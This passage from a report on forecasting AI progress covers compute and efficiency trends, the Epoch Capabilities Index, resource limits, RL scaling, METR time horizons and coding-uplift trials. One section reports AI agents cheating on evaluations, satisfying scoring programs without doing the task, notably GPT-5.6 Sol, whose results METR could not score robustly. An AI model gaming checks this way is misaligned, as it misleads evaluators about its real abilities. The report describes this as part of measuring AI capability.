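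Growth of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of it. Another explanation is that some innovations become more valuable as compute grows. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by MIT researchers, tested this by training an older type of network, the LSTM, and a modern Transformer at several sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000x, most of it from the Transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and data.

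That extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable. The pattern matters more for timelines, because if much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from running a few good ideas at a larger scale, that progress will slow when compute growth does.

### Combining the two rates

If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. If compute growth falls to 2x and efficiency still grows 3x, effective compute grows 6x a year. After four years, the first path reaches about 51,000 times the starting level and the second about 1,300 times. The slower path takes about six years to get as far as the faster one does in four.

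| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute after four years, training compute growing 5x | Effective compute after four years, training compute growing 2x | Time the slower path needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 51,000x | 1,300x | 6 years |
| 6x | 810,000x | 21,000x | 5.5 years |
| 16x | 41 million x | 1 million x | 5.1 years |
| 3x, slowing in proportion to compute | 51,000x | 110x | 9.3 years |

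A compute slowdown matters less if algorithms can improve quickly without compute growth. The last row assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute growth. Compute growth of 2x a year is 43% as fast as 5x on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly efficiency gain falls from 3x to about 1.6x, and the same total progress takes more than twice as long. Forecasters who agree on every current growth rate can therefore disagree by years about the effect of a slowdown.

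Forecasts based on effective compute also need an estimate of how much it improves capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers raised effective compute by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year.

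They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and warn that progress there may slow significantly if compute growth slows. This share may be too high, because the best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 already existed. They count a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI's trend would give about 14-fold over the same period.

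### The trend in capability

Forecasters can also extrapolate capability directly instead of its inputs. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve on either side of that point. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time. One would expect a straight line if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability.

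The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so growth between the two was close to the trend.

Linking the index to a milestone is harder. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Ho and colleagues therefore translated their scale into METR's time horizon, which correlates closely with it. Their trend implied a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks).

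Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% success, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI compared eight curves for each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated.

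Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines predicted them best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The second line was two to three times as steep as the first. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their training on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

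The result only weakly constrains long-range forecasts. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures almost as well as the two lines did. Over six months such curves barely differ, but over five years they give very different dates. All three accelerating measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models for the tasks. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

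In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model raised the possibility of a second acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the model was about on trend by outside estimates of its ECI but ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal index. He considered a single model too little evidence of an acceleration. He thought the existing trend would be enough to bring something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two.

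### Power, chips, money and data

All these extrapolations assume that the inputs keep growing. In 2024 Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips would allow that growth to continue until 2030. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as much as Grok 4 took, would probably be feasible by then. If training compute grows fivefold a year, companies would reach that size in early 2029.

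Power has not stopped the expansion so far. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 already appear in companies' plans. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, to 1.5 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit). It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

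Chip supply is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year up to the end of 2025, and the world's total grew about 3x in 2025.

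The leading companies can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

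Money then becomes the tightest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need savings or outside finance to grow further. To keep frontier compute growing fourfold once the leading companies have used up their headroom, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

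Longer training runs can make up the difference only temporarily. Their duration has grown 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that, on this trend, runs would last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Developers are unlikely to train for longer than a year, since newer chips and algorithms would overtake the model before it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

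Training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year, or 39-fold over four years. People do not write new text anywhere near that fast. Companies therefore use more AI-generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments where models learn by trial and error. The data limit depends partly on how well training on these sources works.

### Does reinforcement learning scale?

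In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies use it to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scaling RL improves models far less per unit of compute than earlier kinds of scaling did.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how accuracy on a mathematics competition changes with RL compute, and the other shows how it changes with inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for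 o3, the next major model in the series, fits this pattern.

Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold for the same gain. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold.

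Scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once RL matches pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord expected at most one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5. After that, most gains would have to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

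One reply is that companies will look for better RL methods instead of running the old ones a million times longer. Ord's charts show the slope for one company's methods from 2024 and 2025. The Epoch AI review cites later experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which improved RL algorithms changed the slope.

Longer thinking is also getting cheaper. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing power grew 2.6x. A model too expensive to use widely when it comes out may be affordable a year or two later.

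In the eleven months after Ord's post, the ECI frontier stayed close to its trend. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but not direct evidence against his account of RL, because he expected inference to keep delivering gains. His premise that pre-training had stalled looks weaker, because Mythos costs about five times as much to use as the model before it, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times larger.

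### What happens when growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay METR's time horizon. They start from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Under these assumptions the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then:

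Growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every fourteen. The last row of the table above uses the same assumption.

To test part of the model, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differ in size but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider evidence from only two families decisive.

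One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because the time horizon at 80% is shorter today, so more progress is still needed when growth slows.

Two of their inputs now look pessimistic. They extrapolated the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, but recent models have improved faster, which would put more milestones before the slowdown. They also assumed that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. They state that this assumption rules out the possibility of automated researchers improving algorithms without much more compute, which might speed up progress even as spending levelled off.

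Effective compute would keep growing after a slowdown around 2030. Even with flat spending, companies would add chips for years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and research would continue. But the increase would be smaller each year, which is why many forecasts give AGI a lower chance of arriving in any given year after the slowdown.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks AGI will take up to 10 billion times today's effective compute, and considers it equally likely to arrive during each of the ten tenfold increases. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the probability of AGI rises by about 12 percentage points a year, reaching 47% by the end of 2030. If growth in compute itself then falls to 2x a year, the probability rises by 8 points a year, or only 5 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. At 5 points a year, the forecaster's 90% date moves from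 2034 to 2039, while the median hardly changes. Halstead's August forecast for an Automated Coder has a similar but more extreme shape, with 21 years between its median and its 90% date.

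## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents can complete

Whitfill and colleagues used compute to forecast METR's time horizon. Many forecasters skip compute and extend the trend in the time horizon itself. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so they can compare it with the length of real projects, which they can't do with FLOP or index scores. To get a date, a forecaster takes the current horizon, chooses the length of task AGI must be able to complete, counts the doublings between the two and multiplies by the doubling time.

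### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task.

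METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a score, an attempt succeeds if the score reaches a threshold based on human performance.

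In the last step, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

Probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. β sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer, and so how far apart the two horizons are.

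For example, the Mythos preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85 (using natural logarithms). The curve then gives the model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a 167-hour (one work-month) task.

The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace, as one of the method's main authors explains in a note from METR (2026). People often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. The labour must also form a single unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group publishes its measurements, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

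### The measurements so far

The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, METR's page and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
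| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the full period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

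Choosing a later starting year therefore more than halves the doubling time. A shorter period reflects current methods better, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope. The long-run trend has already proved too slow. Starting from o3, a doubling every 207 days predicts tasks of about 7 hours by May 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Mythos.

The 89-day doubling time needs a small correction. In March 2026 METR (2026) fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme values. The fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. At the January rate, the time horizon doubles eight times in two years. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

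Later estimates of the doubling time, including Kokotajlo's, are close to four months. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a technology writer, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index has risen 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

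### From a time horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a work-month and 7 to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a work-month in June 2027 and a work-year in September 2028.

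The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and for the 80% time horizon, which starts from Mythos's 3.1 hours. The last row is the upper end of Kokotajlo's range for full automation of coding.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | 3.4 | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | January 2028 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
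| One work-month, 80% success | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| One hundred work-years, 80% success | 16.0 | March 2030 | September 2031 | September 2035 |

If task length doubles every four months, moving the threshold from the bottom of Kokotajlo's range (one month) to the top (a hundred years) delays the forecast date by about three and a half years. If it doubles every seven months, the delay is about six years. Measuring current models cannot settle which threshold is right, because that depends on what a company needs from AI before it can do without human engineers. The AI Futures Project treats the threshold as an uncertain input to its larger model.

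All of these dates are based on the time horizon doubling at a steady rate. Many forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because an agent that can plan, check and revise its work well enough for a six-month project may need few new skills for a twelve-month one. An AI that could match people on projects of any length would have no finite time horizon, so on this view growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AGI.

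The shape of the curve matters much more when the threshold is high. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI agents would then reach a time horizon of one work-year at 50% success in early 2028, instead of September 2028 with a constant doubling time. They would reach a hundred work-years at 80% success in January 2029 instead of September 2031. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the time horizon would pass every finite length by September 2029.

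METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend in task length for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data give wildly different ceilings. These tests use data from before most of the recent speed-up. They also can't show what happens at task lengths no model has reached, where slower growth in compute could lengthen the doubling time, as Whitfill and colleagues expect.

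### How reliable the latest figures are

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks because too few of those tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest.

The effect was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20. The confidence interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the recent rate, so the apparent jump from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in two months may be largely noise.

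Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off from their jobs to do it.

The human times are a source of error even for shorter tasks. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although the estimate may rest on a few attempts and excludes people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, accounts for these uncertainties. Including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some people fail is probably harder than it appears from the times of those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

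The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all tasks are twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. A 2.3-fold change in horizons is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by about five months if each doubling takes four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would take an average tester longer than measured, and the true trend is faster than the measured one.

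William Fithian's objection concerns the slope. METR assumes in its formula that each tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

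The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, which may explain part of the speed-up METR found in models since 2023. It can't explain the growth after o1, which was all above the easy stretch. The time horizon went from 40 minutes with o1 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months.

Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR searches the attempts for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure and puts the model slightly behind Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gives the highest figure, which would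 mean the model had passed the work-month a year before the four-month trend would have reached it. METR considered none of these figures robust.

A forecaster who wants to know what work an AI can replace would naturally count cheating as failure, but this may understate the model's ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. If task length doubles every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress.

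METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents the group's newest evidence on public models. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR can use the new set to measure models beyond the 16-hour limit, although it is still difficult to measure how long people take to complete such long tasks.

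### Reliability and Ord's failure-rate model

An agent that fails half the time would be of limited use in many jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the 50% time horizon does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He points out that the curve looks much less impressive at 80% success, and that nobody has the data to draw it at 95% or 99%.

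The human testers were not very reliable either. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) succeeded. On METR's tasks, the 80% time horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one, doubling every 204 days in the original data compared with 207. If that continues, a stricter standard delays the forecast date by a fixed number of doublings.

Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that gives the size of that delay for any success rate. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, so its chance of success halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, like the amount of a radioactive material:

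Probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

h is the 50% time horizon, as in METR's formula. The 80% time horizon should then be about a third of h, and the 99% time horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours could complete 14-minute tasks with a 99% success rate.

Measurements fit Ord's model only roughly. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons, while Ord's formula predicts they would be three times shorter. For Mythos, the ratio was at least five.

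Results for GPT-5 suggest why. Its 50% time horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate per minute were the same for every task, GPT-5 would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these. With six attempts per task, the number METR now makes, it would then get the same result every time on fewer than one task in ten, rather than the observed two in three or so.

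A version of the model in which the failure rate varies by task can explain both findings. The agent fails on some short tasks because they involve something it cannot do, which makes its 80% time horizon shorter than Ord's formula predicts. It also completes some very long tasks because it is well suited to them. For a work-month task, Ord's formula with a single failure rate gives Mythos a success rate of 0.07% and METR's curve gives 12%, but both figures are extrapolations because neither is based on tasks that long.

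The two formulas agree more closely on how much longer it would take to reach high reliability. For 99% success on a work-month, the 50% time horizon would have to reach about 11,500 hours in Ord's model and 38,000 hours on METR's curve. At four months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2029 or early 2030. The trend reaches a work-month at 50% success in June 2027, so if AGI needs 99% reliability on month-long tasks, Marcus's objection pushes the forecast back by two to two and a half years. AGI would need less reliability if other agents or people could check the work and have it redone.

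### Test tasks and real work

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, unlike much professional work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark therefore shows almost nothing about whether AI could soon replace knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences: the tasks involve no other people or agents, they rarely limit the agent's resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

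To test how much messiness affects agents, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel and whether its environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that pattern holds for real work, messiness delays the date when agents can complete tasks of a given length but doesn't change the doubling time. However, even the messiest of these tasks could be scored automatically, and METR later found that success drops substantially when people judge all of an agent's work instead.

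The test also depends on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, because the maintainers already knew the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a 16-hour horizon may be only one to three hours of an experienced employee's time. If the horizon doubles every four months, closing that gap takes 9 to 17 months.

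Time horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for using ordinary computer programs. Time horizons grew exponentially on most of them, but from very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year at the recent rate, so AGI could come several years after the time horizon for software tasks reaches the length it requires.

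OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks of the company's researchers on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, METR had already measured a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for a model from February.

Naam used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80% time horizons on real work. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives estimates on METR's scale that are 33 and 41 times as long. The difference between contractors and experienced staff could explain a factor of 5 to 18, which would leave a factor of two to eight for messier work and other causes.

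A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

OpenAI's published percentages partly support him. Putting them into METR's formula, with each group of tasks represented by its middle length, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% time horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Four percentages are too few to establish a trend, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those used to fit the curve. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. But if the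 result holds up, agents' ability to do difficult work is improving much faster than their reliability on simple work, and METR's finding that the two time horizons grow together does not hold for real research.

METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement of this kind is harder to train than coding or mathematics, because the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. A forecast that uses the software time horizon to measure progress towards AGI therefore assumes that judgement will improve at a similar rate, or that AGI does not need it.

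## Extrapolating coding speed-up, revenue and automation

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland and colleagues explained that the time-horizon threshold for an Automated Coder (AC) is unknown and that there is disagreement over how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

Test tasks also don't capture what happens when people use AI in their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes a similar point and proposes tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time. Forecasters have so far relied mainly on two measures of AI in use, the speed-up it gives software engineers and the revenue of the leading AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic published another, an index of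 how much of its research is done by AI.

### The three-parameter model

A coding uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. Lifland and colleagues therefore model uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assume it doubles at a constant rate. Their model needs three inputs: today's uplift, the doubling time, and the uplift at which AC arrives.

Months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

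Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today and 20x at AC, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at his medians.

| Input changed | New value | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
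|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today | 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today | 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | 4.2 | May 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC | 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
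| Uplift at AC | 100x | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The uplift at AC matters least. Raising it from 20x to 100x delays AC by only a year. Today's uplift matters more, especially if it is low. An engineer would hardly notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but it shifts AC by almost a year, because the extrapolation uses uplift minus 1, which is five times larger at 1.2x.

The 20x figure is still a judgement. The project's full model gives an uplift of 32x at AC in the median case. Its forecasters lowered the figure because the model leaves out coding tasks that AI can do, but less efficiently than people.

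A high uplift also doesn't prove that AI can work alone. The definition of AC requires that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. At an uplift of 20x, losing the AI would cut the company to a twentieth of its current speed, so it would meet the definition only if AI alone could maintain more than a twentieth of that speed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that AI alone might produce nothing, however much it speeds people up, if one step still needs a person. At 20x, engineers would spend only three minutes on what used to take them an hour, which leaves little that only they can do, but we can't tell from the uplift figure whether any of it is essential.

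Kokotajlo's own median for AC was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's date. He based it mainly on the full model, which also uses revenue and time horizons and assumes that uplift grows faster as AI automates more coding and research. Halstead thought the growth could slow instead, because AI's technical skill may improve faster than its judgement about what is true and its willingness to do what users intend. If good work needs all of these, the ones that improve more slowly will eventually limit uplift.

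### Trials with developers

The strongest evidence on how much AI speeds up coding today should come from randomised trials. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

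A task that takes 19% longer with AI implies an uplift of 0.84x. The three-parameter model only works when uplift is already above 1x, because it repeatedly doubles uplift minus 1 until it reaches 19. Here uplift minus 1 is negative, so doubling it will never reach 19.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed. The estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, and Kokotajlo treats the second as roughly a lower bound.

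METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the speed-up. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI.

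For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them by 4% and cuts the other two to one hour each. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures an uplift of 1.04x, while the uplift on all ten is 1.27x. The true uplift would reach 2x only if the developer held back about half of the tasks. The absence of some developers may matter more than the withheld tasks, because those who rely most on AI were the least likely to take part.

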